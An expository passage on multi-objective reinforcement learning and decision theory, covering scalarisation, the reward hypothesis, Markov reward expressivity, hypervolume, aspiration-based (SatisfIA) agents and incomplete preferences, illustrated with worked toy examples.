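### The blind spot of weighted sums

The most common scalarisation is a weighted sum, w₁x + w₂y, with non-negative weights. The balanced policy scores 4w₁ + 4w₂, which is at most 8 times the larger weight, while one of the other two policies always scores 10 times the larger weight. So no choice of weights selects (4, 4), even for a camp that badly needs both wood and water.

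If the balanced policy scored (6, 6), it would win whenever each objective had between 40% and 60% of the total weight, because (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), whereas (4, 4) lies in a dent behind it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes points like (4, 4) as lying in concave regions of the frontier. A weighted sum never selects them, for the same reason that a dent in an achievable set doesn't change its support function.

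A non-linear rule can select (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10) if it rewards balance strongly enough. The minimum of the two scores is 4 for (4, 4) and 0 for the other two options. The sum of their square roots is 4 for (4, 4) and about 3.2 for each of the others. The sum of their squares is also non-linear, but it favours the extremes, with 100 for each of them and 32 for (4, 4).

### Averaging first or scoring first

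The robot could also toss a coin each morning and fetch only wood or only water. Its average would be (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Whether the coin is really better depends on when the scoring rule u is applied. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *scalarised expected return*, u(E[x]), from the *expected scalarised return*, E[u(x)], where x is the vector of totals. If u is the minimum, the results are:

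| Policy | Average first, u(E[x]) | Score first, E[u(x)] |
|---|---|---|
| Only wood | 0 | 0 |
| Only water | 0 | 0 |
| Four of each | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |

Averaging first suits a camp that can store its supplies, since only the long-run amounts matter, while scoring first suits one that needs both supplies every day. The order makes no difference if the score is a weighted sum.

Scoring each day's loads before averaging is ordinary expected utility, with the loads as the outcome and their minimum as the utility. Having two objectives is therefore compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Averaging the loads before scoring can violate independence. Under this rule, a day of only wood and a day of only water both score 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to score 0 too, but the coin toss scores 5.

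### Is a scalar reward enough?

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that reward maximisation could account for intelligence itself. They gave the example of an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, which might have to learn how tides move pebbles and how to persuade people to help. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also argued that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases, whereas specialised methods rarely generalise.

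Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations can miss the best compromise. They also argued that vector rewards are the more general kind, because a scalar reward is a vector with one entry. A further objection is that a robot trained on a scalar reward adapts more slowly when needs change. If the camp suddenly needs water instead of wood, a robot that has tracked the two separately can switch almost at once, while one that has seen only a combined score has to learn from the new score.

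They also make a weaker argument from biology, that an animal's drives can't be merged into one signal, partly because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees that animals have many drives but points out that a fixed function can merge them, with any context-dependent weights included in the state. On this view, the obstacle is that some drives set a minimum to meet instead of a quantity to maximise.

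The blind spot doesn't refute the reward hypothesis either, because a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. A designer could give the robot a reward each evening equal to the smaller of its two totals. In a forum post about the dispute, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They accept that non-linear scalarisation is possible, but note that the agent may then receive no reward until the end of an episode. They also report that for some problems in their work on side effects, finding a safe policy took much more tuning with a single objective than with several. They concede that multi-objective learning usually needs more computation and has less mature algorithms.

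### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences a scalar reward can represent. If preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). Each step's reward can then be the change in utility from that step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

A reward of this kind may depend on everything that has happened so far. Under the minimum rule, a load of water is worth 1 to a camp that has one load of wood and nothing to a camp that has no wood. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1:

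u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

They state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. For example, when γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between an even gamble between "t then A" and B, and an even gamble between "t then B" and A. Both gambles include t half the time, so the agent must not care whether t delays history A or history B.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, both depending only on the step, such that

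u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the expected value of u represents the preferences.

The camp's minimum rule fails the fifth axiom. A load of water and a load of wood are each worth 0 alone, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0. After a load of wood, a load of water is worth 1 more than another load of wood, so the left-hand side is 1. A designer can fix this by making the robot's state include the loads delivered so far. A reward of 1 for each load that completes a pair then depends only on the current step.

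More memory doesn't fix a violation of independence, because the histories already record everything. Bowling and colleagues show that an objective with a constraint on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety margin at or above zero. Plan A earns 3 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns 9 with a margin of −2, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked, which earns nothing and has a margin of 2. Plan A then averages 1.5 with a margin of 1, and plan B averages 4.5 with a margin of 0, so the company prefers B.

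Whether the theorem settles the reward hypothesis depends on how one connects rewards with preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to the syntax of a language and the preferences it represents to the meaning. Different reward functions can represent the same preferences, just as different utility functions can. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho call this one natural choice and suspect there are many others. They cite work from 2025 on goals such as keeping a total within a range.

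### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

David Abel and colleagues began this line of work with *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Suppose the robot fetches just two loads, and a policy is acceptable if it brings one load of wood and one of water. The acceptable policies are wood then water and water then wood, and the unacceptable ones are wood twice and water twice. Each pair of policies contains the same four steps (wood first, water first, wood second and water second), so both pairs have the same combined reward. A Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

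Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves a problem of this form with two rewards and a minimum for each. For the robot, one reward can count loads of wood and the other loads of water, with a minimum of 1 for both. Miura also gives exact conditions in terms of how often each policy takes each action in each state:

- A vector reward with minimums works if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones.
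- A single reward with one minimum works if and only if no mixture of unacceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones.

The robot's task meets the first condition but not the second. If all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one, a vector reward always exists. But the proof may use a separate objective to exclude each unacceptable policy, and these objectives may not correspond to anything a person cares about.

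Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the acceptable ones. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several objectives. If a scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking as such a rule, some weighted sum of the objectives does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a scalar Markov reward therefore can't rank policies by their worst objective, by giving one objective strict priority, or by how many thresholds they meet.

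This test is more demanding than requiring only that the reward make one particular policy optimal. A Markov reward that does that always exists if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger test because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

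Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction "always be able to return to the start". It concerns what the robot could do, so it is a requirement on the robot's achievable set. In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no route back and penalise them. But if a bridge collapses, other states may lose their route back, and the list will be wrong. They prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. A scalar reward can therefore protect an option, but only if someone already knows which states preserve it.

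In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. They found that if each history's total reward is scored before averaging, and the scoring rule may be any function, several rewards can express no more than one. This is because one can choose a single reward that gives every history a different total. The history can then be recovered from its total and given any score.

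Averaging first can express more goals, such as making a particular history at least 50% likely with no preference for going higher. An expected utility can't express this goal, because if it favors making a history more likely at 40%, it also does so at 60%. But to express every goal of this kind, Subramani and colleagues use a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, so an environment with ten states and four actions would need 400 rewards.

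Strict priority can even make it impossible to rank policies by a numerical score. Suppose safety always comes first, speed only breaks ties, and both vary continuously. A score would need a separate range for each level of safety, but there are more levels of safety than separate ranges on the number line. These comparisons cover only policies that depend on the current state, and they don't show which objectives an agent could learn in practice.

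### Learning rewards from comparisons

Designers often fit a reward to people's comparisons instead of writing it by hand. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why pooled comparisons may not fit any scalar. Suppose three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds of them prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. For any scalar reward r,

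[r(1) − r(2)] + [r(2) − r(3)] + [r(3) − r(1)] = 0

so the three differences can't all be positive. A model that is too coarse to tell the answers apart hides the cycle, but it also loses real distinctions. A vector with one entry per person would record all three rankings, although it wouldn't determine which answer to give.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that two options are incomparable, as when one drive is faster and the other safer. They treat this answer as evidence that objectives conflict, rather than discarding it as is usual. They learn a vector reward from the answers and aim for a Pareto frontier of policies instead of a single best policy.

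This makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss function, so training may settle on a poor solution. Roughly, the reason is that "incomparable" should be a likely answer when the first drive is much faster but less safe, or much slower but safer, and an unlikely answer when the drives are the same. The loss for that answer is then higher for identical drives than at either extreme, which is impossible for a convex function. The method also assumes the designer already knows how many objectives there are.

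### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare frontiers by their *hypervolume*, the size of the region that a frontier dominates above a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is the area of a union of rectangles, each with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at a point on the frontier.

With the reference point at (−1, −1), the robot's three policies have rectangles of 11 × 1 = 11, 1 × 11 = 11 and 5 × 5 = 25. To avoid counting overlaps twice, divide the union into vertical strips:

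- from x = −1 to 0 the height is 11, which gives 11;
- from x = 0 to 4 the height is 5, which gives 20;
- from x = 4 to 10 the height is 1, which gives 6.

The hypervolume is 37. Without the policy at (0, 10), the first strip would have a height of 5, so that policy adds 6. With the reference point at (0, 0), the policy's rectangle has no width, so the policy adds nothing, although it brings the most water.

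| Reference point | Hypervolume | Added by (0, 10) | Added by (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 37 | 6 | 16 |
| (−10, −10) | 316 | 60 | 16 |

Moving the reference point can also change which frontier has the larger hypervolume, even though the robots' abilities stay the same. Suppose a second robot has a single policy that scores (5, 5). With the reference point at (0, 0), its hypervolume is 25 and the first robot's is 16. With the reference point at (−1, −1), its hypervolume is 36 and the first robot's is 37.

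Hypervolume accounts for points that weighted sums miss, such as (4, 4), which adds 16 to the hypervolume in every row of the table. But hypervolume is still a volume, so its ranking also depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Choosing from a frontier

A frontier is a menu of policies, so the formula for the value of flexibility applies to it. Suppose three kinds of camp are equally likely. One needs only wood, one needs only water, and the third values the smaller of the two amounts. If their scores share a common scale, the frontier is worth (10 + 10 + 4)/3 = 8. The best single policy is (4, 4), which is worth 4 to each camp, so keeping the frontier adds 4. A designer who used only weighted sums would find only the two extreme policies, which are together worth (10 + 10 + 0)/3 ≈ 6.7.

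A designer who knows more about the possible scoring rules can keep fewer policies. Vamplew and colleagues use the term *coverage set* for a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every scoring rule under consideration. If the possible rules are all weighted sums, the coverage set can omit (4, 4).

They illustrate the advantage with a mining company that could risk breaking its sales contracts to explore for a larger deposit. The managers know the penalty for breaking a contract but not the damage to the company's reputation. Suppose normal work earns £10 million, and exploration earns an average of £16 million before any penalty but has an even chance of incurring a £4 million penalty. If the reputational damage would cost £h million, exploration is worth £(14 − h/2) million on average, so it is better than normal work when h is below 8. An agent can learn policies for many values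 of h at once, and the managers then need to judge only whether the damage would exceed £8 million.

Vamplew and colleagues want the people who use a system, not its engineers, to make the final decision. But the engineers still choose which objectives to measure, and that choice affects which policies are on the menu. A policy that brings three loads of each is not on the robot's frontier, but it would be if the engineers added quietness as an objective and it were the quietest policy. With enough objectives, almost every policy is on the frontier.

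People who share a camp may also want different policies, and the frontier doesn't determine whose choice should count. If the robot has to choose each morning without asking anyone, somebody must in advance give it a scalarisation or another rule for choosing.

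## Objectives stated as target sets

The camp could name the results it would accept, such as an average of three to five loads each of wood and water a day, instead of choosing a scalarisation for the robot. The set of acceptable results is then the goal, and nobody measures its size. The robot succeeds if its expected totals fall inside the set.

### Satisficing

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a similar idea, which he called *satisficing*. A person sets an aspiration level and accepts an option that reaches it, without looking for the best one. Suppose someone selling a house wants at least £300,000 and receives offers of £290,000, £310,000 and £340,000, in that order. A satisficer refuses the first offer, accepts the second when it arrives, and stops looking. Someone who maximises subject to the same threshold uses it only to rule out the first offer, then waits to compare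 the other two and takes £340,000.

An aspiration level sets a minimum but no maximum, so an agent that always takes the highest offer also meets it. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, therefore distinguish satisficing from aiming at a particular expected value. An agent aiming for an expected value of 5 misses its target if it expects 8.

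### The evaluation vector and the feasible set

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents to meet such targets. Dima, Fischer and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024, slightly corrected in 2025). They assume that the environment is known and has finitely many states, and that the agent cannot return to a state after leaving it.

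Each step changes d quantities, called evaluation metrics, by a vector f(s, a, s′) that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The sum of these vectors over the whole task is τ. This total resembles a sum of vector rewards, except that a higher value of a metric, such as the temperature of a room, need not be better.

The *aspiration set* E₀ is a convex region with flat faces, and a policy fulfils it if E[τ] lies in E₀. In one of Dima and colleagues' examples, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. The metrics are apples, oranges and money spent, and E₀ contains every combination with ten pieces of fruit in total and a cost of at most €10.

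The *feasible set* V(s) contains every expected total the agent could still obtain from state s. In a final state it contains only 0. For earlier states, the calculation works backwards, like the Bellman equation, but with sets instead of maxima:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [f(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

V(s) = all mixtures of the sets Q(s, a)

Adding two sets means adding each member of one to each member of the other. At the start, V is the agent's achievable set with every probability distribution replaced by its expected totals. Some policy fulfils the aspiration if and only if E₀ overlaps this set.

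### One step by hand

Suppose the agent has one decision left and two actions, which are worth 2 and 8 on average. To hit a target of 5, it takes the second action with probability p, where

8p + 2(1 − p) = 5

so p = 1/2. In general, p is the target's position between the two values, as a fraction of the distance from the lower to the higher. If any expected value from 4 to 6 is acceptable, p can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

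An agent could handle a long task in the same way, by tossing one coin at the start and maximising or minimising the metric throughout. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer call this catastrophic for safety. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their method instead sets a new target at every step, which lets the agent take moderate actions.

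### Passing the target on

In Heitzig, Dima and Fischer's example, a household robot goes to the market, where it can buy three or six apples. Walking always gets it there in time, but the bus arrives in time only with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing.

| Action | Feasible expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 |

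Suppose the target is 2.5. The robot could walk to the market with probability 5/6 and stay at home otherwise. If it walks, its target there is 3.

The robot could also take the bus for certain, because 2.5 is within the bus's range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, and the robot buys six apples with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

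When the target is an interval, the agent passes a shifted copy of it to each possible next state. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to state A, where expected totals from 0 to 10 are feasible, or state B, where the range is 4 to 6. The range for the action is then 2 to 8, so a target of 6 to 8 amounts to "at least 6". The target's centre, 7, is five sixths of the way from 2 to 8. The agent centres each shifted copy at the same fraction of the state's range, which is 8.33 in A and 5.67 in B.

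- In A, a copy of the target centred on 8.33 fits, so the new target is 7.33 to 9.33.
- In B, a copy centred on 5.67 would extend beyond 6, so the agent shrinks it to 5.33 to 6.

Averaging a value from each new target gives a result between 6.33 and 7.67, inside the original target. The agent started as a satisficer that accepted the maximum, but in A the maximum of 10 now lies outside its target. Dima and colleagues point out that their algorithm can therefore avoid maximisation in more situations than satisficing does.

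The proof that the method works repeats this check at every step. The targets the agent passes on always average to something inside its previous target, so by induction the expected total of the whole task lies in E₀. The guarantee holds only if the agent's model predicts the probabilities correctly and the initial target was feasible.

### Two metrics

With several metrics, a feasible set can have a great many corners. Dima and colleagues approximate it from the inside with d + 1 *reference policies*, whose expected totals form the corners of a simplex. With two metrics, this is a triangle. Each state has its own triangle, and so does each action in that state. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

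1. Draw a line from the centre of the target to each corner of the state's triangle, and list the actions whose own triangles the line crosses.
2. Pick one action from each of the three lists, by any rule, and a fourth *free* action from all those available.
3. Give each picked action a target of its own, by shifting a copy of the current target into the action's triangle and shrinking it if necessary.
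4. Find probabilities for which the average of these targets lies inside the current one, making the free action as likely as possible.
5. Draw an action with these probabilities and pass its target on to the next state.

Step 4 always has a solution because the corners surround the centre of the target. The other three actions can therefore offset any effect the free action has on the average.

Suppose the camp's robot has one decision left. Its reference policies are to fetch only wood, which scores (10, 0), to fetch only water, which scores (0, 10), and to rest, which scores (0, 0). The free action brings six loads of wood and two of water. If the target is an expected score of exactly (4, 4), the robot can take the free action with a probability of at most 2/3, because a higher probability would bring more than four expected loads of wood. If the target allows three to five expected loads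 of each, the limit rises to 5/6. At that limit, the robot fetches only water with the remaining probability of 1/6, and the expected result is 5 loads of wood and 3.3 of water.

A wide target therefore gives the agent more freedom now. Passing on a smaller target also makes the averages in step 4 easier to fit, but leaves less freedom later. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking the target evenly, so that with ten steps to go, it loses a tenth of its original area at each step. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, an earlier sketch of the method, describes cutting off whatever part of the shifted target doesn't fit. Cutting preserves more of the target than shrinking, but it can add new edges at every step, which slows later calculations.

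If the target is itself a simplex, the time needed to choose an action at a given numerical precision grows at most in proportion to d⁴ times the number of actions, where d is the number of metrics. Passing the target to the next state takes time at most proportional to d³. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

Before it starts, the agent also has to find suitable reference policies. Each attempt requires one backward pass through the environment, but Dima and colleagues could not prove how many attempts are necessary. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, and the average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1. The simulated environments were random trees with ten steps and two actions per state, so the computation needed in realistic environments remains uncertain.

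### The claimed gains

SatisfIA argues that maximising an objective is unsafe unless the objective matches what people want. A target in the middle of the feasible range removes the pressure towards extremes. It also gives the agent more policies to choose from, because usually only one or a few policies maximise a metric, while many give it a mid-range expected value, such as 5. The agent can choose one that also meets safety criteria unrelated to the task.

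Dima and colleagues suggest several such criteria. For example, the agent could stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states with a high *disordering potential*, which is the entropy of the future if the agent tried to make events as unpredictable as possible. In a deterministic world where every action leads to a different state, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. An agent with three binary choices left in such a world has eight possible futures, so its disordering potential is 3 bits.

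This criterion again scores a set by its size, but the agent now tries to keep its own options few. It has the same weakness as other counts, since dividing the states more finely can change the score.

### Choosing among acceptable policies

When several policies meet the target, the agent needs a way to choose between them. If it ranks them by a safety score and takes the best, it is maximising again, and errors in the score could matter as much as errors in a utility function.

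Dima and colleagues reply that the agent should not optimise the safety criteria either. It can choose each candidate action at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−β Σ αⱼgⱼ(a))

where gⱼ(a) is the action's penalty on criterion j. Safer actions are more likely, but none is certain. Heitzig and Potham's proposal for AI systems that increase human power softens maximisation in a similar way. The formula still adds the penalties into one number, so someone has to choose the weights αⱼ and the sharpness β. The scalarisation has moved from the task to the safety criteria, although the target limits what it can do.

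Sensible-looking criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can also fail. Suppose an agent must add 14 apples to its stock within a week and can pick or eat up to six a day. One rule keeps the remaining target near the middle of the feasible range, so the agent picks six apples, the daily limit, on each of the first two days. Another rule is meant to keep each day's harvest small, but the agent picks none for four days, then two, and then six on each of the last two days.

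Dima and colleagues argue that an action chosen at random, without any criteria, is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument depends on harmful actions being rare on the list, but the list may contain a hundred versions of one harmful action.

### Risks behind an average

The vaccine clinic could meet its target, an expected stock of 90 to 110 doses, by tossing a coin to choose between stocking 0 and 200 doses. The expected stock would be 100, but neither of the two possible stocks is acceptable.

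If the clinic repeats the task often and can store the doses, the deviations tend to average out. For a single decision, the agent can prefer actions that keep the variance low. In another of Heitzig, Dima and Fischer's examples, an agent can buy at most one apple a day for two days and has a target of one. If it rescales the target to fit each action's range, it buys an apple with probability one half each day, so half the time it gets none or two. If it keeps the target at one whenever an action's range allows this, it always gets exactly one. Both methods have an expected total of one apple.

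A firmer reply is that the clinic could add a second metric, equal to 1 if the stock ends below 50 doses and 0 otherwise, and require its expected value to be at most 0.01. The coin toss then fails, because its expected value on this metric is 0.5. Dima and colleagues describe targets of this kind, which set minimum probabilities for desired events and maximum probabilities for undesired ones. Such targets protect only against events that someone thought to list.

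### A wrong target

A target can be as badly specified as a utility function, although it limits how far an agent pursues the mistake. If the clinic's stock count includes expired doses, an agent could meet the target with 100 useless ones. An agent that maximised the same count might fill a warehouse with them.

A target set does little to limit maximisation when it lies near the edge of the feasible range. With actions worth 2 and 8, a target expected value of 7.9 requires the higher action more than 98% of the time, so the agent behaves almost like a maximiser. Whoever sets the target therefore needs to know roughly what is feasible. Metrics left out of the target are also unconstrained, and the agent might push one of them to an extreme while keeping the listed ones within bounds.

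Changing the units of the metrics and the target together doesn't change which policies fulfil an aspiration. But it can affect safety criteria such as the total variance, as well as the search for reference policies, because that search uses angles.

### Maximisation in disguise

Let G(π) be 1 if policy π fulfils the aspiration and 0 if it doesn't. If the target is feasible, the policies that fulfil the aspiration are exactly the ones that maximise G. A critic could conclude that a target set is just another objective to maximise.

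The rewriting is correct, but it works for any behaviour, since one can always define a function that is 1 for what an agent did and 0 for everything else. If that were enough to make an agent a maximiser, every agent would count as one. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig uses "optimize" only for searching for the maximum or minimum of a given function. By that definition the algorithm does contain optimisation, for instance when it makes the free action as likely as possible. However, it does not search for the highest value of a metric that describes the world, except when it computes the reference policies that serve as boundary points.

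G also isn't an expected utility, because it averages the results before scoring them. For the clinic's coin toss, G is 1, but the probability of ending with 90 to 110 doses is 0. If the clinic instead gave utility 1 to every final stock in that range and 0 to the rest, this would be an ordinary utility function, and the agent would maximise the probability of ending in the range.

That version could again push an agent towards extremes. An agent that is 99% sure it has 100 doses can raise its chance of success by counting them again, then by guarding the warehouse, and there may always be more it could do. Dima and colleagues' agent has no such incentive, because it treats its model as correct and stops adjusting once the expected total is in the target. But its guarantee depends on the model being correct.

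An agent with a target set could also meet its target by building or hiring a maximiser. Ruling this out would require a further constraint on what the agent may cause other agents to do.

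## Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked

The vaccine clinic doesn't mind whether its expected stock is 95 doses or 105, because both are acceptable. A person can also have no preference between two options without considering them equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. As Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the student might know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find neither better.

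### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone prefers neither A nor B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A that she prefers to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B. If she doesn't, she has a preferential gap between A and B. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. Sartre's student would probably still be torn if he could contribute slightly more to the war.

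The test shows that the options aren't tied, but not why. Wang disagrees with a minority of philosophers who think such choices are hard only because the person doesn't know enough.

Someone who can't detect small differences can also pass the test. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person with a single utility function who notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and A, B and A+ have utilities of 5, 5.5 and 6.1, she prefers A+ to A but can't tell B from either.

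A coin flip can distinguish this case from a conflict of values. Suppose she gets her choice of A+ or A on heads, and the same unrelated prize on tails either way. The two gambles are only 0.55 apart, so she no longer prefers the one with A+, which violates independence. A person with conflicting values would still prefer it, because A+ is better than A by each of her standards.

### One utility function or a set

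The two columns of utilities for the three stations, which earlier described two possible travellers, can also represent two standards that a single traveller applies to every trip. The fast coast train scores (10, 3), the slow coast train (9, 2), the mountain train (2, 9) and the city train (0, 1). She considers one train at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both standards. She therefore prefers the fast coast train to the slow one, and any of the other three trains to the city train. She does not rank the mountain train against either coast train, so it passes the small-improvement test.

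Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person might not always be able to decide between two options. They suggested that utility would then become a vector, but they didn't develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function u and weakened its connection with preference:

- if p ≻ q, then p has a higher expected utility than q;
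- if p ∼ q, then p and q have the same expected utility.

These conditions work in only one direction. Adding the traveller's two columns gives the trains 13, 11, 11 and 1, which satisfies both conditions. Doubling the mountain column before adding gives 16, 13, 20 and 2, which also satisfies them but puts the mountain train first. Maximising either function selects a train that no other train beats, but we cannot tell from either function which pairs she leaves unranked.

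Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered the preferences exactly by using a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

This is a *multi-utility representation*, and the functions in U are continuous. They prove that a reflexive and transitive ranking of lotteries has such a representation if and only if it satisfies independence and a form of continuity, which requires that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. The theorem assumes that the set of possible outcomes is compact, as every finite set is.

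The proof resembles the one that recovers an achievable set from its support function. By independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of p − q. The directions that make an outcome no worse form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone is closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function. If the ranking is complete and doesn't rank everything equally, the cone is a single half-space, so one utility function is enough.

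*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo Sr., 2002, anonymised draft) also shows how to recover Aumann's single function by adding up a suitable list of functions from U with positive weights. The preferences do not determine the weights.

The set U is unique only in a limited sense, because some functions can be added to it without changing the preferences it represents. These are the functions made by multiplying members of U by non-negative numbers, summing them, adding a constant or taking limits. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they become identical once all such functions have been added to each. For example, adding the sum of the traveller's two columns leaves the traveller's preferences unchanged.

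With two columns, she prefers the slow coast train, at (9, 2), to a gamble at (4, 1.8) that gives a 40% chance of the fast train and a 60% chance of the city. Adding a function that gives 1 to the fast train and 0 to the others leaves this pair unranked, because the gamble scores higher on it.

Ranking by unanimity lets each function have its own scale. Doubling the mountain column changes none of these preferences, whereas it moved the point at which Station A overtook Station B when the traveller averaged over two tastes. But unanimity leaves every conflict between the coast and the mountains unresolved.

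### Unbeaten or best

An agent with gaps can't always choose the best option, because there may not be one. Benavoli and colleagues discuss two replacements:

- the *unbeaten rule* allows any option that no available option beats;
- the *best-somewhere rule* allows any option that is best under at least one utility function in the set.

At Station B, both rules allow the slow coast train and the mountain train, and both exclude the city. Suppose the station gains a train to the lakes. Whether she may take it depends on its scores and on which functions are in the set:

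| Lake train's scores | Unbeaten | Best in one of the two columns | Best under some weighted average of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (5, 5) | Yes | No | No |

No other option beats the lake train at (5, 5), but no weighted sum selects it. The same was true of the camp robot's policy at (4, 4).

Adding all the weighted averages of the two columns to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. But the best-somewhere rule excludes a lake train at (8, 8) when the set has only the two columns, and allows it when the averages are included. The rule therefore depends on how the set is written down, while the unbeaten rule depends only on the preferences. If she can also choose by tossing a coin, an even chance of the slow coast train or the mountain train scores (5.5, 5.5) and beats the lake train at (5, 5). With coin tosses and all the weighted averages, the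 two rules agree except in borderline cases.

### The money pump

Neither rule determines which of the allowed options she takes, and this freedom can cost her something when choices come in sequence:

1. She holds a ticket for the fast coast train, A+.
2. A trader offers her a ticket for the mountains, B, in exchange. She has no preference, so she may accept.
3. He then offers her a ticket for the slow coast train, A, in exchange for B. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.

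She ends up with A, which is worse than A+ by both of her standards, even though she could have kept A+. This can't happen to someone with complete and transitive preferences. If such a person finds B at least as good as A+, she prefers B to A and refuses the second swap. Otherwise she prefers A+ to B and refuses the first. Johan Gustafsson, who proposed the expected-compromise measure of freedom, has defended completeness with a money-pump argument.

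The argument assumes that she accepts swaps she is merely allowed to make. If she swapped only for something she prefers, she would keep A+. But that rule can also leave her worse off. If she starts with the slow coast ticket and can get the fast one only by first swapping for the mountain ticket, she'll refuse that swap and be left with the slow ticket.

The trader's scheme also requires her to ignore the future or abandon her plans. If she knows both offers in advance, she can see that her final ticket will be A+, B or A. Because she prefers A+ to A, she can plan to end with A+ or B. The plan protects her only if she sticks to it, because she still has no preference between B and A when the second offer comes.

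Another assumption is that she learns nothing between the swaps. The traveller who chose Station B over Station A gave up the fast coast train, and 60% of the time she ended up on the slow one. She was still right to choose B, because she didn't yet know what she would prefer. If she can learn between swaps, the same sequence of tickets can be reasonable because it keeps her options open.

Gustafsson's defence also assumes that what an agent may choose now depends only on the options she can still reach. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that she can avoid the loss by following a policy that takes her past choices into account. For example, she could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After trading A+ for B, she would refuse A, which is worse than A+, and keep B. She wouldn't have suffered a sure loss, because B and A+ are unranked.

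### What the policy costs

Under this policy, two people with the same preferences and the same tickets on offer can have different choices open to them. Someone who starts with B may swap it for A, but someone who gave up A+ to get B may not. Her choices depend on her history even though her preferences don't depend on the menu. She could restore the premise by treating "the slow coast train after giving up the fast one" as a separate outcome, but this would make the list of outcomes much longer.

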